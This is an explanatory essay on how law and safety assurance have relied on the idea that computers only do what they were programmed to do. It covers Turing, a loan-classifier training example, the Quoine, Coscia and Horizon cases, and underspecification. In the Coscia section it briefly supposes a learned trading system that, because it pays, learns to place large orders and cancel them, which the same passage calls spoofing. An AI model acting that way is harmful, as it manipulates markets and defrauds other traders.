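# The premise that computers only do what they are programmed to do: how law and safety assurance relied on it, and what has changed with learned systems

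## What does "a computer only does what it was programmed to do" claim?

Judges and engineers have long relied on the premise that a computer does only what people programmed it to do. Both traced a machine's behaviour back to instructions that a person had written. When a computer caused a loss, judges could ask what the programmer knew and wanted. Engineers used the premise in assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe or does what it should. They could read a program and check it against its requirements, the written statements of what the system must do.

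Learned systems challenge that reasoning because their behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that people wrote. Examples include spam filters, face recognition and the models behind chatbots. People still write the training program, but not the behaviour that results. The premise combines several claims, so whether it still holds depends on which claim is meant.

### Lovelace's note and Turing's two answers

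Discussions of this claim usually start with a note that the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas about the machine, Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

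Lovelace thought the engine could tell its operators something new, although later readers often took her statement to mean that a computer never could. In the same notes, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, so long as somebody knew the series of operations. One use she had in mind was in astronomy, where astronomers had published about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the moon's motion, but rival calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them.

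Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea of thinking machines and answered it twice. His famous first answer was that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He blamed this mostly on his own hurried calculations, and added that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. This is a fairly weak reply to the premise, and Turing did not expect it to silence anyone. It shows that a programmer can fail to foresee what a program will do, but not that a more careful programmer would also have failed, which is what a court would want to know.

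The second answer comes near the end of the paper, where Turing proposes to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher's ignorance comes from the method rather than from haste. Turing also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had noted in 1949 that Lovelace's words did not rule out a machine that learns; she just had no evidence to suggest one.

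### Four claims in one sentence

Lawyers and engineers have leaned on four different claims inside the premise, for different jobs.

One claim is that people wrote the instructions that determine the machine's behaviour. A court can therefore examine a person's conduct, and an engineer can check the written instructions. Aviation is the clearest example of the engineering use. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the main standards for aircraft systems and software as based on the assumption that developers specify behaviour explicitly, so that an inspector can trace each requirement to the code.

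Authorship is of little use without prediction, the claim that someone can read the instructions and tell what the machine will do. Courts need it to judge what a defendant knew and whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind. Engineers need it because they can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If they can see from the code that it treats every income above £30,000 the same way, a few tests can cover that whole range.

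The mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed this claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), citing checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but argued that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, too late to prevent anything.

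The premise also implies that when a machine departs from what its makers intended, an investigator can trace the fault to a line of code, an input or the hardware. The computer scientist Bertram Raphael wrote in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 2* (1977) that a computer always does exactly what its instructions tell it to do, unless a circuit has failed. Lawyers use this claim to work out who pays. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), people usually hold the operator responsible for simple machines such as cars and refrigerators, and sometimes the manufacturer when the machine behaves differently from its specification. Engineers rely on the claim when they find the cause of a fault, correct it and test again.

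Turing anticipated where this claim would fail. He distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working properly produces a false statement. He thought a machine that generalises from examples is bound to make errors of conclusion occasionally. An investigator will not find a broken part that explains these errors, because the machine is working properly.

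Finally, the premise claims that a machine's purpose is its author's purpose. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, defended this claim against Wiener a few months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's rules. A court needs this claim for mens rea, the mental state (intention, knowledge, recklessness) that a crime or some civil wrongs require. The machine has no such state, so the court looks for the programmer's. Assurance applies the same claim through requirements, which record the purpose. Code that meets all of them and contains nothing else should have only the functions that someone asked for.

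### A loan rule and a loan classifier

A bank's lending software illustrates the difference between writing and training. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three things such software can automate: rules people have already written by hand, informal judgments people made in the past, and the search for new rules that predict an outcome, such as whether borrowers repay.

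In hand-written software, a person writes the whole behaviour and anyone can read it. For example, a bank's lending committee might decide to approve anyone who earns at least £30,000 and has missed no more than one payment in the past year, and a programmer types in that rule. An applicant who earns £29,000 will be refused, and the code shows that the £30,000 threshold is the reason. Barocas and colleagues point out that programmers still mistranslate policies, or fill gaps in vague ones with their own judgment, and that software has bugs. Flawed software contributed to the convictions of hundreds of British postmasters for theft or fraud, so hand-written code was never as transparent in practice as the premise implied. But the fault was in a line of code that somebody could, in principle, find.

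Now suppose the bank has no written rule, only 10,000 old applications and a record of what its loan officers decided. A programmer picks a formula:

score = (a × income in tens of thousands) + (b × missed payments) + c

A positive score means approval. The numbers a, b and c are the weights, which the programmer sets to zero and training then adjusts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the usual training method, supervised learning, in its guidance on machine learning: a cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the expected output, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the model more accurate.

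A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into an estimated chance of approval. With all weights at zero, that chance is 0.5 for every applicant. The first old file shows an applicant with £40,000 and one missed payment, whom an officer approved. The right output was 1, so the estimate was 0.5 too low. The program multiplies a tenth of that error, 0.05, by each input and adds the result to the matching weight. Now a is 0.2, and b and c are each 0.05, which raises the estimate for this applicant from 0.50 to about 0.71.

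For now, b is positive, so a missed payment counts in the applicant's favour. Files in which officers refused someone with missed payments will push b back down. After many passes through the 10,000 files, the weights settle at, say, a = 0.9, b = −1.3 and c = −2.2.

A person wrote the formula and chose the inputs, the cost function and the size of each step. The resulting model has only three weights, so a person can read much of its behaviour from them. The income needed with a clean record is about £24,400, and each missed payment raises it by about £14,400. But nobody at the bank chose those figures, and perhaps no loan officer would recognise them. So even when a model is small enough to read, its behaviour may not be something a person wrote. As models grow, they also become harder to read. In a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, the weights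 can number in the billions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say that people cannot interpret them.

### Deterministic, predictable and written by a person

Arguments about the premise often treat three properties as one. A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. It is predictable if someone can tell the output in advance, which depends on who is predicting, what they have to work with and how much time they have. The third property is whether a person wrote the behaviour.

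Turing wrote a deterministic program whose output an observer could not predict from its earlier replies. It ran on the Manchester computer, used only 1,000 units of storage, and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. Someone with the code could work out the answer, given some patience.

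| System | Deterministic? | Predictable? | Did a person write the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written loan rule | Yes | Yes, by reading it | Yes |
| Turing's Manchester program | Yes | From the code, but not from its replies | Yes |
| Hand-written program for a lottery draw | No | Only the odds | Yes |
| Loan classifier with three weights | Yes | Yes, by simple arithmetic | No |
| Large neural network with fixed weights | Yes, if the hardware and software repeat the same arithmetic | Partly, from tests | No |

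The last row causes the most confusion. Once the developers stop training a network and freeze its weights, it is a fixed piece of arithmetic. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls this "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's first approvals will cover only learned AI. They also say that the outputs of such models are neither random nor unpredictable, since similar inputs get consistent responses. That seems a little generous, because the same paper lists unintended behaviour in edge cases among the unsolved problems. They are still right on their main point, that the logic comes from correlations in the data and no human wrote it as a requirement.

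Determinism is still useful because it lets an engineer repeat a failed test and an investigator replay an accident. But neither of them can use a network's repeatable output for one input to predict what it will do with a different input.

### "But the training code ran exactly as written"

A defender of the premise could reply that training is also a program, and that it did what people wrote it to do. It went through the files, measured the model's errors, adjusted the weights and stopped.

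All of that is true, and Turing addressed it in 1950. He asked how the rules of a learning machine can change if they are supposed to describe completely how the machine will react. He answered that the basic rules never change, and that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. The comparison is a good one because the Constitution sets out how Congress passes a tax law, but nobody can work out the tax rate by reading it.

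So the premise holds for the training code. But the applicant's refusal came from the classifier, and the inferences that courts and engineers used to draw do not carry over from the training code to the classifier. The same code produces a different classifier when it is fitted to another bank's files, or to repayment records instead of officers' decisions. The code, files and starting values together determine the weights, but the files record thousands of separate decisions, and nobody wrote them as instructions. Someone reading the code can learn that training will fit the weights to the files, but the code does not contain the £14,400 figure.

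The classifier can refuse an applicant whom any sensible officer would have accepted, even when every line of code is correct, the application form is accurate and the hardware is sound. The bank then has no line of code to correct. It can collect more files and train the classifier again, but the new weights may change the results for other applicants as well. The bank wanted sound lending, but the code only aims to reduce the gap between the classifier's output and the officers' recorded decisions. If the officers used to refuse people for bad reasons, a classifier that copies them closely still succeeds by the only measure anyone wrote down. EASA reaches a similar conclusion for aircraft, describing a shift "from programming to learning" that existing assurance methods do not fit.

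Computer scientists recognised early that the premise proves little. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), adapted in part from the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, quotes an unnamed researcher who called the statement "indubitably true" but added that it "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". His reason was that a programmer can write general rules for adaptive behaviour without understanding their distant consequences, after millions of operations and repeated contact with an environment. He was defending the possibility of intelligent machines, but the same reason applies just as well to liability.

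The best current version of the objection rests on human choice rather than on the code. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that people specify the objective of every machine-learning system and select its data and setting, so the chain of human intention never breaks. This is hard to fault as a description of how people build these systems, but their intentions now cover less of what the systems do. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose makers shaped the odds but chose no particular roll, and accepts that an engineer who trains a model does not know which words it will produce for a given user. (Hilbert also writes that a programmer does know what a deterministic algorithm will produce, but Turing's experience suggests otherwise.) On this account, people answer for the design and for the kinds of harm they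 could foresee. That may be a sound basis for liability, but it differs from the premise, under which one could trace a particular act of the machine to a particular instruction and the person who meant it.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the idea of a "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that nobody can predict the behaviour of learning machines even in principle, so in some situations no human is responsible for it. Critics reply that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Matthias's argument works only if responsibility requires predicting the specific act. The bank could not have predicted which applicants its classifier would wrongly refuse, but it chose the files, put the classifier to use, and could have checked a sample of the refusals before anyone complained.

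## How did courts build the premise into the law?

Judges have used the premise to hold companies to what their computers did, to determine what a trading firm knew, to prove that a trader meant to break the law, and to decide whether a computer's records were accurate. In each case, the reasoning is roughly that a person wrote the instructions, so the court can look to that person rather than the machine. Some of these cases depended on the premise much more than others, and those are the hardest to apply to learned systems.

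### An insurer blames its computer

An early example is the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a US federal appeal about a Kansas driver's car insurance. Bockhorst's policy lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to Richard Dame, State Farm's local agent, and went to tell Dame about the accident.

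Dame picked up the letter at about 1 p.m. and forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. On the Monday he told a claims adjuster, who told the claims superintendent, and the superintendent warned the head of the division that issued policies. State Farm's witnesses testified that by then the payment was already in the computer and staff could not remove it. Without data on the accident or the time of payment, the computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October and waited more than five weeks before telling Bockhorst that he had no cover.

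The case depended on waiver. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right only if it knows the facts and intends to give the right up. State Farm argued that it had no such intention, and that the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of "the inexorable processes of a computer". The judges rejected this, writing that a computer operates "only in accordance with the information and directions supplied by its ...", and that if it "does not think like a man, it is man's fault". They added that the result was avoidable. State Farm had conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident, and that the policy would have restarted at 1 p.m. if he had written down the time.

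The remark about programmers does not quite fit these facts, because no programmer made any of the mistakes. Dame left two facts out of an envelope, and the policy division let a notice go out four days after hearing about the accident. The court decided the case on an ordinary rule about companies, that State Farm had to answer for what any of its divisions knew. It used the premise only to reject the excuse that something other than State Farm's own people had caused the reinstatement.

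A court could reach the same result without the premise, because State Farm had chosen to let a computer send notices in its name and Bockhorst could not know which ones a person had checked. That reasoning applies however the machine works. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in 2024 when Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's advice.

### Contracts that nobody reads

By the 1990s, companies' computers were placing and accepting each other's orders, and lawyers were unsure whether a contract could exist when no person on either side knew about it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act settled the question. American state law commissioners completed this model law in 1999, and nearly every state has since adopted it. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool that someone uses to start a transaction or respond to one without a person reviewing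 each step. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the terms they reached.

In their official comment, the drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense, such as an employee who buys supplies for a firm. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". They relied on the premise by assuming that a program could act "only within the technical strictures of its preset programming".

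The drafters also saw that this assumption might not last. Citing a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, they wrote that artificial intelligence might allow computers to learn from experience and even devise new instructions for themselves. If that happened during the life of the Act, they added, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

This was far-sighted for 1999, but it lets judges reinterpret the rule without giving them guidance on how to do so. The rule on forming contracts may not need much reinterpretation. It already binds people to terms that nobody saw, and a company that uses a learned system has chosen to trade that way just as much as a company that uses a hand-written program. The drafters' reason for the rule holds up less well than the rule itself. Cases that depend on what the company knew are harder.

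### What did the programmer know?

A company can owe money without knowing it, but some contract disputes depend on what one party knew when the deal was made. If software makes the deal overnight, nobody may know about it until morning. That happened in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), in the Singapore International Commercial Court. The judge, Simon Thorley, noted that neither the lawyers nor the court had found any earlier authority on whose knowledge counts.

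Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, keeping standing offers to buy and sell so that other users always had somebody to trade with. One of its programs set those offers using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. Nobody noticed, partly because the program's warning message was switched off. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the orders that remained, that two customers could no longer repay ether they had borrowed, so it bought ether on their behalf at the best price on offer.

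The best price on offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally set its prices using the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of the software, knew that it would stop running if it had no orders to work from, so he had typed in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. He had started with a much higher number, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. The fallback price was still around 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

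Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which lets a court treat a contract as void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. Singapore courts also have a more flexible power, under the rules of equity, to set a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Either way, Quoine had to prove B2C2's state of mind, but no human at B2C2 had been aware of the trades.

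Quoine suggested asking what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor that night. Thorley thought this wholly artificial, since everyone had chosen to trade without any human involvement. He looked instead at what the programmer knew. The programs, he wrote, were deterministic. They "do and only do what they have been programmed to do" and "have no mind of their own". He compared them to a kitchen blender, where the knowledge that matters is that of the cook who fills it and switches it on. For the trading software, it was the knowledge of the person who caused it to work as it did, which meant Boonen at the time he wrote the relevant part. Thorley found that Boonen had not known of any mistake, so B2C2 won.

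Thorley limited this to the programs in front of him. He expected the law to develop, particularly for computers that create artificial intelligence and so might be thought to have minds of their own. He declined to generalize about the legal relationship between computers and the people who program or control them. He quoted Lord Briggs, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, who had written in a patent case the year before that courts were used to finding the governing mind of a corporation and would no doubt do the same for robots.

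Quoine appealed, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with Thorley's approach. They reasoned that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because the contract came from the program's output and the output came from the parameters the programmer had set. Thorley had looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. The majority extended the inquiry up to the moment of the contract, because a programmer might learn later that other people were making a mistake and leave the software running to profit from it.

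Academic critics of the trial judgment had objected that nobody can know of a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that a programmer has to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. It said a court should ask whether the programmer, when writing the program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of that.

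On this test Quoine lost again. Boonen had never thought about customers who traded with borrowed money. He knew that the order book might empty and that the fallback price would then apply, but he thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in detail how they could happen. He had wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unusual happened. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They did not strictly need the test to reject the mistake defence at common law, because they had already held that the customers were wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

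Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He accepted that the mistake did not concern a term, but thought equity should set the trades aside. He objected that the majority's test left out the circumstances of the actual deal, which normally matter most to courts. If a seller writes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will see the error immediately. Under the majority's approach, Quoine had to show that every conceivable trade at the fallback price could only be a mistake, and it would always fail if the programmer had any sensible reason for including such a price.

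Lord Mance would have asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's own reaction left little need to speculate, because early the next morning it had emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority had read the same email as a sign of good faith, since someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reported one. Lord Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that people who trade by computer agree to be bound by the results of an obvious malfunction.

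The majority could fairly reply that the parties had agreed to a system in which neither would see a trade before it was final, so a court that reviewed trades afterwards would give them something they had not bargained for. Software also trades quickly, and B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Quoine could also have protected itself in other ways. Thorley listed seven precautions it had not taken, including a term allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, which it added five months later. Those missed precautions are probably the best reason for the result, and they have nothing to do with what Boonen was thinking.

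The programmer's-knowledge test worked in *Quoine* because one man had typed in the single fallback price and could explain in court why. The judges attributed this to the software being deterministic, which the majority took to mean that a program does just what someone programmed it to do. But the two properties are different. A bank's loan classifier is also deterministic once training has stopped, yet nobody at the bank chose how heavily it penalises a missed payment. A judge applying the majority's test to such a system could identify its programmers, but none of them would have set the number in dispute.

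Lord Mance's test would work better for learned systems. He wrote that the law must adapt to algorithms and artificial intelligence. Under his test, a court would consider only the trade, the state of the market and how a reasonable trader would react to them, so it would not need to identify a person who determined the price. However, the test would leave more trades open to challenge.

### A program designed to cancel its orders

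Boonen could have had an innocent or a guilty motive for his fallback price, so the court had to rely heavily on his explanation. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit treated the program's design itself as evidence of what its owner wanted.

Justia's summary of *United States v. Coscia* (2017) describes how Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned a program that placed small and large orders on opposite sides of the market at the same time. To buy a few contracts cheaply, the program would place a small order to buy at slightly below the market price, and then several large orders to sell. Other traders, seeing what looked like a large supply, would lower their prices until one of them filled the small order. The program would then cancel the large orders, and could reverse the process to sell the contracts at a profit, all in less than a second.

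This is spoofing, which US law defines as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders also cancel orders constantly, so the crime depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. Coscia's program placed orders far faster than he could form an intention about any of them. The prosecution therefore had to infer his intent from the program.

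The evidence concerned both the program's design and what Coscia had asked for. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the software, testified that it cancelled the large orders after a short time, as soon as anyone filled part of one, or once the small order had gone through. The program therefore avoided having its large orders filled, although ordinary orders are placed to be filled. This was consistent with the trading records from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) reports that Park also told the jury that Coscia had wanted a program that would act "[l]ike a decoy".

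Coscia's lawyers compared his large orders to legal ones that also come with conditions for cancelling, such as an order that lapses unless someone can fill it completely and at once. The appeal judges rejected the comparison because a trader who places a legal order of this kind wants it to go through and cancels only if some later condition is met, while a spoofer never wants the order to go through. They upheld Coscia's conviction and his 36-month prison sentence.

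The premise was sound in this case. Arthur Samuel had argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, as specified in advance, and here the specification existed and its author testified. Park had written the code, but the jury could attribute its purpose to Coscia because Coscia had ordered it. The code and the request were also stronger evidence together, because the cancelled orders alone might have had another explanation and a remark about decoys alone might have been careless talk.

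This reasoning would fail if a trading system learned to place large orders and cancel them because doing so made money. Prosecutors would have the same lopsided trading records, but no request for a decoy and no cancellation rule written by a person. Legal scholars have proposed several substitutes for the missing intent, but *Coscia* does not provide one.

### The presumption that the computer was working

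English criminal courts used the premise in a more dangerous way, to decide whether a computer's records were true. They had once been more careful. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to prove that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output, according to a summary by Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

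The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997. It thought that section 69 had become a burden on prosecutors as computers spread and grew more complex, and it relied on the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from mistakes in the data entered. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then applied to computers an older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers and traffic lights, were in working order unless somebody produced evidence that they were not.

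The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) gives the current rule as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary". The presumption is rebuttable, but the company that runs the system usually holds the necessary evidence. A defendant who suspects a fault needs the error logs to prove it, but may have to show some evidence of a fault before a court will order the company to hand them over.

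Tapper's view is the premise in another form. If a computer does only what people tell it to do, then a wrong answer must come from a broken machine or a bad input, and either should be easy to spot. Stephen Mason, a barrister who has criticised the presumption for more than a decade, argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that the Law Commission was wrong to reason from breath-alcohol devices. The comparison is poor because a breath tester does one job and a technician can check it against a gas sample of known strength, while there is no equivalent reference for checking the accounts of thousands of shops.

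### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999, just as Parliament was repealing section 69. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, entered their sales and cash into it, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If the branch had less, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference. The Post Office treated many of these shortfalls as theft or false accounting and brought private prosecutions. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. One of the defendants, Seema Misra, was eight weeks pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000.

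Many of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2019, after more than 500 claimants had sued the Post Office, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. One bug was discovered in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The subpostmistress tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer between her main branch and an outreach branch. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her £24,000 short on paper. Fujitsu investigated and found that the bug had been in the system for about five years and had affected dozens of other branches. The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds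 more by statute in 2024.

The presumption's role in the Horizon prosecutions is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters as an MP, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Horizon's evidence had come before the courts with a presumption that it could not be faulty (Parallel Parliament). But *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the website Post Office Scandal, notes that nobody, as far as its author knows, ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. Its effect was probably indirect. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon worked, so the question came up only if defendants raised it, and they usually had no access to the records that would have answered it.

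Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective could satisfy the section by testifying that the shop's tills had been working normally. A Post Office manager could sincerely have said the same about Horizon, because nearly all of its transactions were correct. A requirement to show that a computer was "operating properly" gives little protection if the people who use it every day cannot tell whether it was.

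The main difficulty with the presumption is that a computer can produce wrong results when nothing in it has broken, and this would remain true even if every witness were honest. A speedometer usually fails because a part has worn out or broken, and its readings then look wrong. When Horizon multiplied the Dalmellington transfer by four, nothing had broken; the terminal, the network and the central computers were all carrying out Fujitsu's code, which was wrong in a situation its programmers had not considered. Turing's distinction between a machine that breaks down and one that works properly but reaches a false conclusion applies here, even though Horizon never learned anything.

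The premise was literally true of Horizon, which did only what people had programmed it to do. But its programmers had not intended some of that behaviour, and for years they did not notice it, because a large program allows far more combinations of events than anyone can think through or test. The premise was therefore an unsafe basis for trusting a computer's records long before learned systems arrived. Still, because the code was written by hand, Fujitsu could eventually find the fault, reproduce it, count the branches it had affected and correct it, and the High Court could examine all of this.

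Lord Beamish told the Lords that Capture, a Post Office branch accounting program that predated Horizon, had also been faulty. It relied on floppy disks that became corrupted, he said, and "the program was wrong" too. He said fewer than 30 Capture convictions were under review. In March 2026 the first of these cases was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal even though the defendant had died.

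In an English court, a defendant facing prison would have to prove that software is unreliable, although software companies have never shown as much confidence in their products as the courts do. The computer scientist Thimbleby points out in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that CrowdStrike, whose security software crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, sold it "as is" and without warranty, like nearly everyone else in the industry. A customer who wanted compensation for a crash would have to accept that software is unreliable.

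### Attempts to replace the presumption

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. One reply, *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), distinguished systems that follow written rules from AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. The distinction matters for any reform because a court needs to know whether a Horizon-style program's code has faults, but with a learned system it also needs to know how often the system is wrong when nothing is faulty, and in what kinds of cases.

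The government was slow to act on the replies, and peers tried to force a change in the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the amendment after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at a possible way forward. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, had supported the proposal in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), arguing that AI and deepfakes made it more important. In March Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a new version that would have abolished the presumption and required court rules giving defendants a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence (Parallel Parliament). Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, agreed that the presumption had to be abolished and asked what had become of a call for evidence that had closed almost a year earlier (Parallel Parliament).

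The minister worried that making prosecutors prove the reliability of every device could bring trials to a halt, because almost every criminal case now involves computer records, from phone messages to till receipts. In the debate published in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, replied that criminal justice had not ground to a halt in countries with stricter rules. He cited a letter from the minister herself describing those rules. In France, for example, a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must pass formal tests before a court relies on their output.

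Lord Arbuthnot nevertheless left a meeting with the minister believing that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than through legislation. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but said that this approach would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron called the approach a "quick fix" and asked for a more careful look at the presumption, given how often AI systems produce plausible falsehoods.

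There is some reason to think they were right about the limits of this route. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members agreed their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers is also common law. If the same limit applies, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system, such as its known faults, which would have helped Misra a great deal. But a court would still begin by assuming that the computer was right.

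American rule-makers have proposed placing the burden on the party relying on the machine's output, though for a narrower class of evidence. Under draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a party who offers such output without an expert witness would have to meet the standard that already applies to human experts, by showing that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. The draft is aimed largely at AI, and its note suggests that judges consider whether a system's training data represents the people in the case. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule was still not in force in December 2026, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

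A judge applying Rule 707 would not start by presuming that the software works. The judge would not need to find a programmer either, because a party can test a learned system's error rate without knowing who wrote which part. But the rule would apply only where a human witness giving the same information would count as an expert, and it would exempt simple scientific instruments. It would cover a probability that two voices match, but probably not a branch balance from Horizon, because a court would treat that as an ordinary business record.

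## What do learned systems do that nobody wrote?

A company defending a learned system in court would probably begin with the system's test results. Developers usually hold back part of their data during training, run the finished model on that part and report how often the model is right. The score is useful, but many different models can have the same score, and it does not show how they differ.

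### Same score, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification. The data and the test do not determine which of many possible rules training will produce.

Their simplest example was an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − γ, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and γ is the fraction of infected people who recover per day. If the growth rate is 0.1, a model with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 fits the early data, and so does one with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. Each early case leads to R = β/γ = 2 others in the first model and 1.2 in the second. The standard formula for the share of the population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, gives about 15% for the first model and 1.5% for the second. Since both models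 fit the early data, the forecast depends on something else, such as the starting values used in the fitting.

Neural networks have so many weights that many different combinations of values can fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on pixelated images. Scores also varied more among copies of a model for detecting eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

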